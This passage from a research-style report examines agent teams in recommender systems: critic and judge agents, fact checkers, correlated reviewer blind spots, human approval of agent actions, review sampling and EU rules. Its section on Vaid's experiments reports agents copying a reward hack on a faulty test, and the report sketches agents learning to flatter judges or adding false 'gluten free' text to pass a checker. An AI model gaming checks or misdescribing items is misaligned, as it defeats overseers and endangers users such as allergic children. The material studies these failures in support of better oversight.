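and a shopper's score is the average over all pairs of titles. This is a rough measure. A "wooden train set" and a "railway bridge" have no words in common, so they count as completely different, although the same child may play with both.

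In the table, a planner is an agent that outlines a strategy for the ranking. Costs and times are for typical shoppers, and the times assume that independent calls run in parallel. The last two columns give NDCG@10, which would average 0.4544 for a random order.

| Arrangement | Calls | Cost of 1,000 lists | Seconds per list | Typical shoppers | Varied shoppers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single call | 1 | $2.17 | 14.5 | 0.7197 | 0.6316 |
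| Profiler, ranker | 2 | $3.28 | 22.3 | 0.7156 | 0.6368 |
| Planner and profiler, ranker | 3 | $4.73 | 23.0 | 0.7100 | 0.6401 |
| Ranker, critic, revised ranking | 3 | $8.31 | 55.3 | 0.6922 | 0.6247 |
| Two rankers in debate | 4 | $9.33 | 62.9 | 0.7209 | 0.6349 |
| Planner, three rankers, arbiter | 5 | $11.21 | 38.4 | 0.7159 | 0.6471 |
| Planner and profiler, three rankers, arbiter | 6 | $12.25 | 44.6 | 0.7198 | 0.6416 |

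For typical shoppers, no team did noticeably better than a single call. The debate scored 0.0012 higher than the single call but cost more than four times as much. The critic scored 0.0275 lower and cost nearly four times as much. That loss is equivalent to the right product slipping from first place to second for about 30 of the 400 shoppers. The critic's lists scored below the single call's in all four categories, and the gap was widest in electronics (0.6602 against 0.7226).

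For varied shoppers, the planner with three rankers and an arbiter did best. Its lead of 0.0155 over the single call equals moving the right product from second place to first for about 17 of the 400 shoppers. Yousefi Maragheh and Deldjoo conclude that a service should use extra agents only for shoppers with varied histories. That seems sensible, but they did not test a system that sorts shoppers this way. Their varied group also includes only the most extreme cases, so the result does not show how varied a shopper's history must be to justify the extra agents.

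The paper reports no confidence intervals, and chance could plausibly account for 17 shoppers. The arbiter's contribution is also unclear. With a planner and a profiler in place, replacing one ranker with three rankers and an arbiter raised NDCG@10 from 0.6401 to 0.6416, at about two and a half times the cost. The gain in the first three places was larger, from 0.5069 to 0.5202. The study did not test a team of only a planner and one ranker, so we can't tell how much of the best score came from the planner.

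All seven arrangements follow a fixed order, and every ranker receives the same ten products, so the results don't apply directly to a manager that gives its workers different parts of a task.

### How a critic does harm

Yousefi Maragheh and Deldjoo blame the critic's lack of grounding. It could not consult a catalogue or look up the right answer, so its comments could be wrong like any other model output, and the ranker acted on them. When the first list was already good, the critic could improve it only a little but could make it much worse.

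A small calculation shows why this matters more for easy cases. Suppose the first list is right for a share $a$ of shoppers. The critic's comments repair a wrong list with probability $f$ and spoil a right one with probability $b$. The share of right lists then changes by

$$(1-a)f - ab,$$

which is positive only if $f/b > a/(1-a)$. If half the lists are right to begin with, the critic only has to repair more often than it spoils. If 70% are right, it has to be more than 2.3 times as likely to repair a wrong list as to spoil a right one.

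The results fit this pattern. The critic lowered the score by 0.0275 for typical shoppers but by only 0.0069 for varied ones, whose first lists were worse. On varied fashion histories, where the single call had its lowest score (0.5943), the critic raised the score to 0.6189. The paper describes the critic as the weakest arrangement throughout the varied group, but its tables show this only for appliances and electronics.

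But this explanation is untested. The researchers could have counted how many good lists the critic made worse, or given a second critic the product descriptions to see whether it did better. I expect the descriptions would be of limited help here, because they don't show which toy a family will buy next.

The test also can't measure the value of a critic that checks facts. NDCG depends only on the rank of the product the shopper bought, so moving a wheat cake to the bottom of the list raises the score no more than moving a harmless product there from the same position. The study is good evidence against asking a model to second-guess a ranking based on taste, but it leaves open whether a critic should check ingredients.

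### Checking claims against the item's description

MADRec's reviewer does check facts. For each candidate, the Semantic Agent in Liu and colleagues' system writes a factual claim about the item and quotes a passage from the item's description to support it. It also gives a preference score $p$ and a confidence $\rho$. A separate small model, built to classify text and not to write it, reads only the claim and the passage. It estimates $\gamma$, the probability that the passage supports the claim, and the candidate's score becomes

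$$p \cdot \rho \cdot \gamma.$$

A film with a preference score of 0.9 and a confidence of 0.8 scores 0.68 if the checker puts the support at 0.95. If the checker puts it at 0.2, the film scores 0.14 and drops down the list. This adjustment happens before the other agent reads the ranking, so a weak claim loses influence while the team can still reconsider.

Liu and colleagues compared the separate checker with self-verification, in which the LLM that wrote the claims also judges them. Macro-F1 is the average of the F1 scores for supported and unsupported claims. Each cell shows the figure for self-verification first, then the separate checker.

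| Dataset | Macro-F1 | Unsupported claims caught | NDCG@10 of the final list |
|---|---|---|---|
| MovieLens | 82.73 / 86.78 | 70.0% / 78.0% | 0.1429 / 0.1487 |
| Amazon books | 81.48 / 85.17 | 67.5% / 75.0% | 0.0303 / 0.0324 |
| Amazon beauty | 81.91 / 85.65 | 67.8% / 75.6% | 0.0723 / 0.0760 |

Human annotators had judged 100 of the 500 claims in the MovieLens test to be unsupported. The checker caught 78 of these and wrongly flagged 20 of the other 400. The LLM caught 70 and wrongly flagged 24.

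The separate checker does better on every measure, but this may not be because it is separate. Liu and colleagues trained it on about 12,300 claims labelled by GPT-4o, while the LLM was given only written instructions. In the comparison of final lists, the LLM's verdict also counted as either 1 or 0, so a single false alarm reduced a candidate's score to zero, whereas the checker gave a probability, which only lowered the score.

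The checker's verdict also depends on which passage the agent quotes. If the agent claims that a cake is gluten free and quotes "gluten-free chocolate sponge", the cake passes, even if another line of the description lists barley malt in the icing. Sending the checker the whole ingredient list would fix this. It would not help with a true but irrelevant claim such as "This is a chocolate cake", which passes even if the profile no longer includes the user's diet.

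MADRec's second reviewer is the judge that merges the two agents' rankings. It reads the debate and the checker's results, then gives the agents weights that add up to 1. For 1,580 of 2,000 MovieLens users, the two rankings were equally good or bad. For 384 of the other 420 users (91.4%), the judge gave more weight to the better ranking.

That rate is high for a judge that runs on the same LLM as the agents and can't see the right answer. Liu and colleagues don't say how often each agent had the better list. If one agent nearly always did, a judge that always preferred that agent would do just as well. But the judge's weights also followed the size of the difference between the lists, with a rank correlation of 0.89, which a fixed preference would not produce.

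Unlike the critic, this judge has evidence to read and can only shift weight between two lists, not write a new one. It therefore can't help when both lists miss the right film. MADRec puts that film in the top ten for only 24.2% of users, so both lists had presumably missed it in most of the 1,580 ties.

### A panel of judges at Taobao

*RecGPT-V2 Technical Report* describes Agent-as-a-Judge, a reviewer made up of several agents. A separate agent scores each aspect of an output. Item tags are scored on the same four aspects that RecGPT-V2's arbiter checks. The explanations shown under products are scored on seven: relevance, factuality, clarity, safety, timeliness, informativeness and attractiveness. A Senior Reviewer then grades the output Superior, Average or Bad. The grade is Bad if any aspect is unsatisfactory, and otherwise depends on how many aspects got good marks.

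The report gives the gain in agreement with human judges as 0.46% for tags and 1.76% for explanations. These are relative gains, equal to 0.38 and 1.21 percentage points (see the first two rows).

| Task and model | One judge, agreement with people | Panel, agreement with people |
|---|---|---|
| Tags, fine-tuned Qwen3 | 82.10% | 82.48% |
| Explanations, fine-tuned Qwen3 | 68.85% | 70.06% |
| Explanations, untuned Qwen3 | 34.23% | 27.64% |

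In a test of 1,000 tags, a gain of 0.38 percentage points would amount to about four tags. Training the judges mattered far more than using several of them. The RecGPT team fine-tuned the judges on human labels, along with bad examples made by pairing outputs with the wrong shoppers. On explanations, the trained panel agreed with people about 42 percentage points more often than the untrained one. Without training, the Qwen3 panel agreed with people less often than a single judge on explanations, but slightly more often on tags (78.64% against 78.44%).

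A good grade from this panel would not protect the parent. "Safety" here means that the text contains no sensitive or personal information. None of the seven aspects measures whether the product could harm the person who receives it, so an accurate and charming line about a wheat cake could be graded Superior.

The team also used the panel's grades as a reward for training the agents. It calls the result a flywheel, because the judges grade the improved agents' outputs and the cycle continues without further human labelling. The cycle would also reinforce any fault in the judges' grading. If the judges overrate flattery, the agents will learn to flatter and their grades will rise. Human ratings are the safeguard against this, and the team did collect some. Annotators found that 40.73% of the new explanations met every standard, up from 36.03% for the previous version. This is a real improvement,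 but most explanations still failed at least one standard.

### Reviewers with the same blind spots

Yousefi Maragheh and Deldjoo warn that a reviewing agent has "the same epistemic blind spots as base agents".

Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, measured how often two models accept the same false claim. If the models accept false claims at rates $p_1$ and $p_2$, and their errors have correlation $r$, then both accept a false claim with probability

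$$p_1p_2 + r\sqrt{p_1(1-p_1)\,p_2(1-p_2)}.$$

Suppose a worker and a reviewer each accept 20% of false claims. If their errors were independent, 4% of false claims would get past both. With a correlation of 0.36, the average that Gorbett and colleagues found for models from the same family, 9.8% get past both. With a correlation of 0.26, their average for models from different families, 8.2% do. If the correlation stays at 0.36 but the reviewer accepts 10% of false claims instead of 20%, 6.3% do.

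In measured results, too, pairing models from different families seems to make little difference. Across 15 open-weight models, it reduced the share of false claims that both models accepted from 9.8% to 8.9% under one method of reading the models' internal activity, but raised it from 8.4% to 8.9% under another. A more accurate reviewer therefore seems more useful than one that is merely different. However, *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that accurate models tend to make more of the same mistakes. If the better reviewer's errors had a correlation of 0.5 with the worker's, both would accept 8.0% of false claims, and most of the advantage would be lost.

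Adding more reviewers has the same problem. Gorbett and colleagues cite a result by Kohli (2026) that a panel of nine leading models provides only about as much independent information as two votes.

Another proposed check does not require knowing the right answers. An overseer asks the reviewer separately whether "this cake contains gluten" and "this cake contains no gluten" are true. A reviewer that accepts both must be wrong about one. But the check finds only contradictions. A reviewer that consistently classifies a cake containing gluten as gluten-free will reject the first statement, accept the second, and pass.

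A simpler precaution is to present a model's work to it as somebody else's. *Self-Correction Bench* (2025) found that models often fail to correct errors in their own output that they would correct in text from another source, with an average "blind spot" of 64.5%. On that evidence, a manager agent should not review its plan in the same conversation where it wrote the plan. But *When Does a Second Model Help?* (Song, 2026), a small study of 30 pieces of code, documentation and presentation scripts, found little difference between reviews in the original session and in a fresh one.

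Song had planted 150 errors in that material. Two reviews by the model that wrote it found 42.7% of them, while one review by that model and one by another company's model found 56.7%. Two reviews by the other company's best model did about as well as the mixed pair, so the improvement may have come from using a more capable model rather than a different one. A cheap model from another company did no better than the original model.

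### A rejected answer can still spread

Even a reviewer that catches nearly everything may not keep a bad idea out of the team. Vaid (2026), in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, gave agents programming problems that each included one faulty test, which correct code would always fail. The instructions forbade writing code specifically to pass that test, but agents could report the fault and stop. They could also read a shared record of their teammates' submissions, with a label showing whether the system had accepted each one.

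In one of the 17 experiments, an AI reviewer read each submission before it went into the record. It rejected all but one of 172 cheats, but 59 (34%) of the 172 workers who then saw the cheat also cheated. In other experiments, about 7% of agents cheated when working alone, and 94% did so after seeing a cheat that the system had accepted. Rejection therefore seems to help a good deal, but to leave cheating about five times as common as when agents work alone. Vaid, however, concludes that it offers little protection.

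The reviewer in this experiment succeeded even though it was the same model as the workers, gpt-5.6-luna. This is a counterexample to the worry that a reviewer will share the workers' blind spots, but the rule was explicit and the violation was visible in the code. A same-model reviewer is more likely to miss a mistake that it would also have made without recognizing it as one.

Vaid suggests that agents copied the cheat because its "accepted" label worked as permission and because the record showed them a method, since the cheat was the only code that passed. Rejecting the cheat removes the permission but leaves the method visible. Reversing an acceptance later is even less effective than rejection. When the record said that an audit had overturned the acceptance, 68% of agents copied the cheat, compared with 96% when it didn't. Warnings from honest teammates worked much better before the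 cheat was accepted than after. Among agents that received a warning, 20% cheated if the record gave the cheat no label, and 82% if it showed the cheat as accepted.

Claude Opus 5.5 did not behave this way. In all 84 runs where it saw a cheat accepted, it reported the faulty test. The tasks were all programming problems, and no one has run a comparable experiment on a recommender.

A similar situation could easily arise in a team of recommender agents. Suppose a checking agent approves any cake whose description includes the words "gluten free". One worker adds those words to the description of a wheat cake, and a better reviewer rejects it, but the exchange stays on a blackboard where the other workers can learn what the first checker looks for. The system could move rejected work to a store that only human reviewers can read. Vaid suggests testing whether this stops the trick from spreading,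 but hasn't yet done so.

An impossible requirement adds to the pressure to cheat. In another of Vaid's experiments, 14% of agents cheated after seeing six honest teammates fail, while none cheated when the record was empty. If the shop has no gluten-free cake large enough for fifteen people, a worker agent needs a permitted way to report that.

### Where to put the check

The evidence favours reviewers with a specific comparison to make. In both designs, the useful comparisons are easy to list.

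| Design | When to check | What to compare |
|---|---|---|
| Pipeline | After the profiler | The profile with the conversation |
| Pipeline | After the search | Each cake's ingredient list with the stated diet |
| Hierarchy | After the manager's plan, before any worker starts | The assignments with the conversation |
| Hierarchy | When a worker reports | The worker's claims with the catalogue |
| Both | Before the user sees the list | Every item with the conversation and the catalogue |

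Checking the profile or the plan takes one model call and can keep an early mistake from wasting all the work that follows. This reviewer should have the parent's own words, and preferably a separate session from the agent that wrote the profile or plan. Checking forty cakes takes forty comparisons. Ordinary software should do these if the catalogue has a gluten field, and a small trained model like MADRec's should do them if it has only a description. In a hierarchy, the checks on different workers' reports can run at the same time. The final check covers the fewest items and can catch mistakes from any stage, but if it rejects the only cake on the list, the system has to search again.

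All of these checks will raise false alarms, and the share of flags that are false will grow as the agents make fewer unsupported claims. MADRec's checker catches 78% of unsupported claims and wrongly flags 5% of sound ones. In its MovieLens test, where one claim in five was unsupported, about 80% of its flags were correct. If only one claim in fifty were unsupported in a working shop, then out of 1,000 claims the checker would flag about 16 of the 20 unsupported ones and 49 of the 980 sound ones, so about three in four flags would be wrong. If the system dropped every flagged cake, it would lose mostly cakes whose claims were sound, possibly including the only two without gluten. It would be better for the system to read the full ingredient list when a claim is flagged.

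## How can people correct agents' decisions in a service with many users?

A reviewer who spots the wheat cake before the parent pays can veto it in a few seconds. The veto doesn't change the profile, the plan or the shop's rules, so the next family with the same need may get the same cake. A correction nearer the cause affects more recommendations, but the agents have to redo more of the work, and a mistaken correction does more damage.

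### Five corrections to one party

| Correction | What runs again in the pipeline | What runs again in the hierarchy | Whom it affects |
|---|---|---|---|
| Veto an item | The explanation of its replacement | The same | One list |
| Restore or remove candidates | The ranker and the explanation | The manager's choice | One list |
| Change the manager's plan | Not available for a single request | Workers with new assignments, then the manager's choice | One request |
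| Edit the profile or memory | Every stage that uses the profile | The plan, any worker whose assignment changes, and the manager's choice | One user, now and later |
| Alter a rule | The changed stage and all later ones | The changed agent and any agent that uses its output | Everybody |

In the party pipeline, a veto doesn't help once the checking agent has dropped both gluten-free cakes, because all 34 remaining cakes contain gluten. The reviewer can restore the two cakes, but has to insert them after the checking agent, which would otherwise drop them again for being too small. The reviewer also has to tell the ranker about the gluten-free diet.

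In the hierarchy, the reviewer can correct a single party's plan by adding "gluten free" to the cake worker's assignment. The decorations and favours can stay, unless the new cake no longer matches the tablecloth. A pipeline has no separate plan for each party, so changing the order of its steps changes it for every customer. When an expert corrects one of TAIRA's written lessons, the manager changes how it handles every similar request, but not other requests.

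An edit to memory has to reach every agent's copy and survive automatic updates, such as the one that rewrites RecGPT-V3's memory every two months.

Changing a rule carries the most risk. If the shop lets two small cakes count as one large one, this parent gets a suitable cake, but other families may get two small cakes when they wanted a large one. Engineers can test the new rule on saved requests before releasing it. After release, every request in a pipeline passes through the changed stage. In a hierarchy, a new instruction for the cake worker affects only requests that involve cakes, while a new instruction for the manager can change every assignment.

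### Does an edit reach the screen?

No company can employ enough staff to correct millions of profiles by hand, but users can correct their own. *SteerEval* (2026), which tests how well such edits work, notes that earlier research largely assumed that editing a written profile would change the recommendations. Meta has since measured whether it does on Instagram.

*CLEAR* (Guo, Mirghaderi and colleagues, 2026) describes a system in which an LLM infers a user's interests from recent activity and shows the user some of them in plain language. The user can add an interest or suppress one. The system stores these edits separately from the LLM's inferences, and the edits take precedence until the user changes them. Conventional models do the retrieval and ranking, so CLEAR is more like a pipeline with one LLM stage than a team of agents.

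In one review, 393 users judged about 88.5% of 7,261 displayed interests to be accurate. Of the interests they rejected, 41% reflected content they had viewed without being interested in it, and 29% were passing interests. A check against the user's history can't find these errors, because the history supports the inference.

Users who added interests and then watched more than ten videos received a matching video the same day for an average of 79.6% of the interests they added. To see which components mattered, Meta randomly assigned users to versions of the system with progressively more components switched off.

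| Component switched off | Fall in same-day delivery |
|---|---|
| Extra weight for the new interest in ranking | 8.7 points |
| Reserved places near the top | 11.1 points |
| Searches for videos on the new interest | 13.7 points |
| All of them | 33.5 points |

The individual figures depend on the order in which Meta removed the components, but the total doesn't. An edit that changed the profile but nothing after it would have lost all 33.5 points.

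Suppressing an interest is harder. Meta's ordinary filter let some suppressed interests reappear. When the system also demoted similar videos, reappearance fell by 11.8% on the same day and by 24.0% at 28 days, but Guo and colleagues don't report how much remained. An occasional unwanted reality show is only a nuisance, but a shop whose customers have allergies needs a firm rule based on the ingredient list.

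Another Meta system, described by Xu, Qi and colleagues (2026), in *Shape Your Feed*, puts buttons under a post that offer specific reasons for wanting more or less of something. After a tap, an LLM updates the user's profile. A smaller model then scores the current candidates against the profile, drops the worst matches and ranks the rest by

$$s = \alpha m + (1-\alpha)e,$$

where $m$ is the match with the stated preference, $e$ is the predicted engagement and $\alpha$ sets the balance. The system searches for new candidates only when the user adds a positive interest, and it does so in the background.

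In a live test lasting several months, dislikes fell by 2.74% and dismissals by 1.70% when the later stages acted on the corrections collected by the buttons. With the buttons alone, dislikes fell by 0.13% and dismissals rose by 0.68%, and neither change was statistically significant.

Users also like being able to make requests in their own words. In *CTRL-Rec*, Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2025) asked 19 users of Letterboxd, a film-rating site, to look for films for eight minutes with genre and decade filters, and for another eight with the filters and a box for written requests. The requests influenced retrieval as well as ranking. On a seven-point scale, participants rated their control at 5.4 with the box and 4.4 without it, and their satisfaction at 5.7 and 4.9. The share of films they marked as interesting hardly changed (16% and 14%). The participants were film enthusiasts, and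 the system gave their requests 99.5% of the weight, so the study gives little evidence about how a commercial service should balance requests against past behaviour.

An edit should also leave the rest of the profile unchanged. In *Controllable and Content-Based Recommendations* (2026), two LLM judges found that edits to colour or clothing category met this standard at least 98% of the time. That result covers only the profile's text, so the recommendations could still change in unwanted ways. Guo and colleagues warn that promoting every match can fill a feed with one topic, so CLEAR promotes a topic less as the user sees more of it.

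Users' own corrections have limited reach because few users make them. Xu and colleagues expect users who rarely touch the controls to get mostly the ordinary ranking. *From Passive Feeds to Guided Discovery* (2026) says that some people feel something is wrong with a feed but can't say what to adjust. Participants in *Beyond Centralization* (2026), a 53-day trial of a recommender with user controls, made 248 settings changes, but people in a trial may explore settings more than ordinary customers would.

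A company could also misread the effect of corrections. On Instagram, users liked 11.55% of the recommendations that matched an interest they had declared and 9.90% of the others, but they spent 10% less time on each recommendation that matched. A company that looked only at viewing time might conclude that it should ignore what users ask for.

### Approval before display, or review afterwards

Some users can wait for a person to check the agents' decisions. A parent ordering a party, for example, can wait a minute for somebody to check the cake. Some agent teams are already slow. Banerjee and colleagues report that their city-trip recommender takes about 87 seconds with commercial models, even when it stops its rounds early. A half-minute human check would fit such a service, though they leave human moderation to future work.

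People can't approve every list in a video feed before it is shown, because the feed has to load almost at once and there are too many lists. If each decision took 33 seconds, about the median for the best approval screen in a study described below, a million lists would take roughly 9,200 hours, or 1,150 eight-hour shifts. Reviewers can only examine a sample afterwards, perhaps with automated checkers to select suspicious cases, and then correct the profile or rule behind each fault. The correction helps the person who saw the bad recommendation only if they come back to the service.

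A shop can combine the two. It can show the party list immediately and hold the order until a reviewer has checked the cake.

Yousefi Maragheh and Deldjoo allow for a human-review module in a team of agents. In a strict pipeline, that module would delay every request. A manager agent could call it only when needed, but a manager that had overlooked a user's diet would not call it. The trigger should therefore be a fixed rule outside the manager's control, such as requiring review of any food order where the conversation mentions a diet.

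Agents waste the reviewer's time when they ask too many questions. *Human Interventions as Labels* (2026) found that the agents it studied asked for clarification on 82% to 93% of requests that were already clear. In one case, a user told an agent to send "the draft addressed to Sam", and the agent asked which draft the user meant even though only one was addressed to Sam.

### How well people oversee agents

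The experiments on human overseers involved office work and everyday errands, so they apply to recommenders only by analogy. They suggest that people often approve bad decisions and sometimes make good ones worse.

*Plan-Then-Execute* (He, Demartini and Gadiraju, 2025) reports a study in which 248 people used an agent for six tasks, such as booking flights and planning a trip to Japan. Some participants could edit the agent's plan and others could not. Within each group, some could approve or change each step as the agent carried it out, while the rest let it run.

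Editing slightly lowered the average quality of the plans, from 3.8 out of 5 to between 3.6 and 3.7. Three plans started out perfect, and participants' edits reduced their averages to between 4.3 and 4.8. Editing improved a badly flawed plan for exchanging currency from 2.0 to between 2.3 and 2.4. The agent ran on GPT-3.5, and a current model would probably write fewer flawed plans, which would make routine editing less useful, for the same reason that a critic does most harm when the first list is usually right.

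Reviewing each step made no consistent difference across the six tasks, but it helped when people could easily spot the mistake by comparing it with the request. In the Japan trip task, the agent often chose an itinerary that didn't fit the instructions. Among people who couldn't edit the plan, 23% got a correct result when they reviewed the steps and 6% when they didn't.

The participants also trusted plans that merely looked sensible. Among those who received a flawed plan for a television repair and couldn't edit it, at most 10% distrusted it. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026), a review of such evidence, describes how experienced programmers also trusted an agent's plan to show what the agent would do.

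People can miss an agent's errors even when they have a detailed trace of its actions. *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues, 2026) reports three studies, each with 12 people using a web-browsing agent. In one task, the agent had to compare the prices of aquarium passes, and ten of the twelve completed attempts were wrong. In six, the agent had estimated a child's price that it couldn't find, and only three of those participants noticed.

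The researchers then tried a display that listed the task's requirements and the agent's assumptions. In the final study, people found errors faster with a version of this display, but their accuracy didn't meaningfully improve. When they missed an error, they were more confident that the agent was right. In the second study, participants who accepted wrong answers had often said that the agent's process seemed reasonable.

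The information on the approval screen seems to matter. In *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow*, Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues (2026) asked 80 volunteers to approve or reject actions by an agent that handled email, documents and purchasing. Half the actions broke a restriction the user had set, and some of these violations could be recognized only from earlier steps. Each volunteer made 12 decisions using one of four screens.

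| What the screen showed | Unsafe actions approved | Sound actions approved | Median time |
|---|---|---|---|
| A short description | 55.0% | 91.7% | 16.3 s |
| The exact details of the action | 43.3% | 90.0% | 23.4 s |
| Those details, the user's restriction and a full log | 32.5% | 87.5% | 38.6 s |
| The same facts, arranged around the action's consequence | 24.2% | 85.8% | 33.2 s |

Most of the improvement came from showing more information. The difference between the last two screens could be due to chance, since the 95% interval runs from 19.7 points fewer unsafe approvals to 3.8 points more. For the party, the best screen would show the parent's "Gluten free" beside the ingredient line that mentions wheat.

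These rates also show why a service shouldn't send everything for approval. If one list in 1,000 were faulty, people using the best screen would reject about 142 of the 999 sound lists and still approve the faulty one about a quarter of the time. They might do worse in practice, because reviewers who rarely see a fault have little reason to stay alert.

Experienced users tend to stop approving every step. Digital Watch's *AI agent autonomy rises as users gain trust in Anthropic’s Claude Code* reports that they let Anthropic's coding agent run for longer but interrupt it more often. According to unofficial notes on the same study at jc-aiwiki, automatic approval was 20% among new users and over 40% among the most experienced, while interruptions rose from 5% to about 9%. Users can interrupt an agent only if they are watching it, which is possible during a long party-planning conversation but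 hardly possible while a feed loads.

### Three thousand random cases

If a fraction $p$ of recommendations is faulty, a random sample of $n$ contains at least one fault with probability

$$1-(1-p)^n.$$

For one fault in 1,000, a 95% chance requires

$$n \ge \frac{\ln 0.05}{\ln 0.999} \approx 2{,}995,$$

or about 3,000 cases. At 33 seconds each, that is 28 hours of work. It assumes that the reviewer recognises every fault. If reviewers missed 24.2% of them, as people did with the best approval screen, they would need about 3,950 cases for a 95% chance of recognising one.

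Estimating the fault rate takes a larger sample than seeing one fault. If the true rate were 1 per 1,000, a sample of 3,000 would contain three faults on average, but a reviewer who found exactly three could conclude only that the rate is probably between 0.2 and 2.9 per 1,000.

Reviewers can find more faults by sampling more heavily where faults are likely. Suppose a shop makes a million recommendation lists, of which 20,000 are for people who mentioned a diet. Of those, 4%, or 800, are faulty, compared with 200 of the other 980,000. Overall, one list in 1,000 is faulty, so a reviewer who checks 3,000 lists at random can expect to find about three faults. A reviewer who checks 1,500 from each group can expect to find about 60.

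The raw result, 60 faults in 3,000 cases, would suggest a rate of 2%, which is twenty times too high. To correct this, the reviewer weights each group's rate by the group's share of all lists:

$$\hat p = \sum_h \frac{N_h}{N}\cdot\frac{x_h}{n_h}.$$

Here $N_h$ is the number of lists in group $h$, $N$ is the total, $n_h$ is the number reviewed and $x_h$ is the number of faults found. With 60 faults in the diet group and none in the other, the estimate is $0.02 \times 0.04 = 0.0008$, or 0.8 per 1,000. A single fault in the other group would raise it to about 1.45 per 1,000, because each reviewed list there represents 653 lists. This sample works very well for finding faults to fix, but a shop that mainly wants a precise overall rate should review more of the large group.

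In a hierarchy, reviewers can also sample some of each kind of plan the manager agent makes. If the manager divides nearly all parties into cakes, decorations and favours, a random sample will contain few of the unusual plans. Sampling each kind gives reviewers a chance to find a bad instruction that recurs in one kind of plan. This gives a rate of faulty plans, but one plan may affect a dozen recommendations, so reviewers have to count the items under each plan to estimate how many recommendations are faulty.

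Disagreement between agents is another easily collected signal that a decision may need review. If a worker reports that a cake is gluten free and a checker disagrees, a person should check the claim. But agents can also agree on a wrong answer, as Reid and colleagues warn, so the sample for human review needs some cases without disagreement. If those cases have no chance of selection, no weighting can recover the overall error rate.

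Twice a week, Meta samples about 8,000 pairs from a live feed, each made up of a video and the declared interest it was meant to match. A separate AI model examines the video itself and judges whether it fits the interest. In the latest round that Guo and colleagues report, 87.2% of the sampled pairs were on topic, with each pair weighted by how often users saw it. The sample includes only videos that the system had matched to an interest, so it misses interests for which users received no videos. Meta's separate measure of same-day delivery covers those cases.

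### What European law requires

The EU's Digital Services Act (Regulation 2022/2065) sets rules for online platforms, such as social networks and marketplaces, that publish material on behalf of their users. These rules generally do not cover a shop that sells only its own stock, and they mostly exempt small companies.

Article 27 of the EU's Digital Services Act requires platforms to explain the main parameters of their recommender systems in plain language in their terms and conditions. The explanation must cover the most significant criteria, why some count more than others, and any options users have to change the parameters. Where a platform offers several ways of ordering content, users must be able to switch between them at any time, directly from the part of the interface where the content is ordered.

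Very large platforms, which the European Commission designates once they reach 45 million monthly users in the EU, have further duties. Article 38 requires them to offer at least one option not based on profiling for each recommender system. Article 37 requires them to pay for an independent audit at least once a year.

These articles don't mention individual agents. A company could describe its manager agent's standing instructions as main parameters, but Article 27 doesn't require it to disclose the plan for a particular party or record which agent rejected a cake. Providing the non-profiling option also takes more than switching off the profiler, because the system may still be profiling the user if the ranker receives the purchase history or a worker can look it up. To check this, an auditor would have to examine what every agent receives.

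Article 14 of the EU's AI Act (Regulation 2024/1689) requires that people be able to understand a high-risk system's limits, stay aware of the tendency to over-rely on it, override its output and stop it. Ordinary film and shopping recommenders aren't on the Act's list of high-risk uses, but a system that targets job advertisements may be, because the list includes recruitment.

The 2024 text set 2 August 2026 as the starting date for the listed uses and 2 August 2027 for AI in certain regulated products. In November 2025, the Commission proposed postponing these dates to 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028 at the latest. Companies should therefore check the current consolidated text for the dates in force.

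Even where Article 14 applies, it concerns the system as a whole. It doesn't specify whether a person must be able to change the manager's plan or restore a rejected candidate, or whether a veto over the final list is enough.
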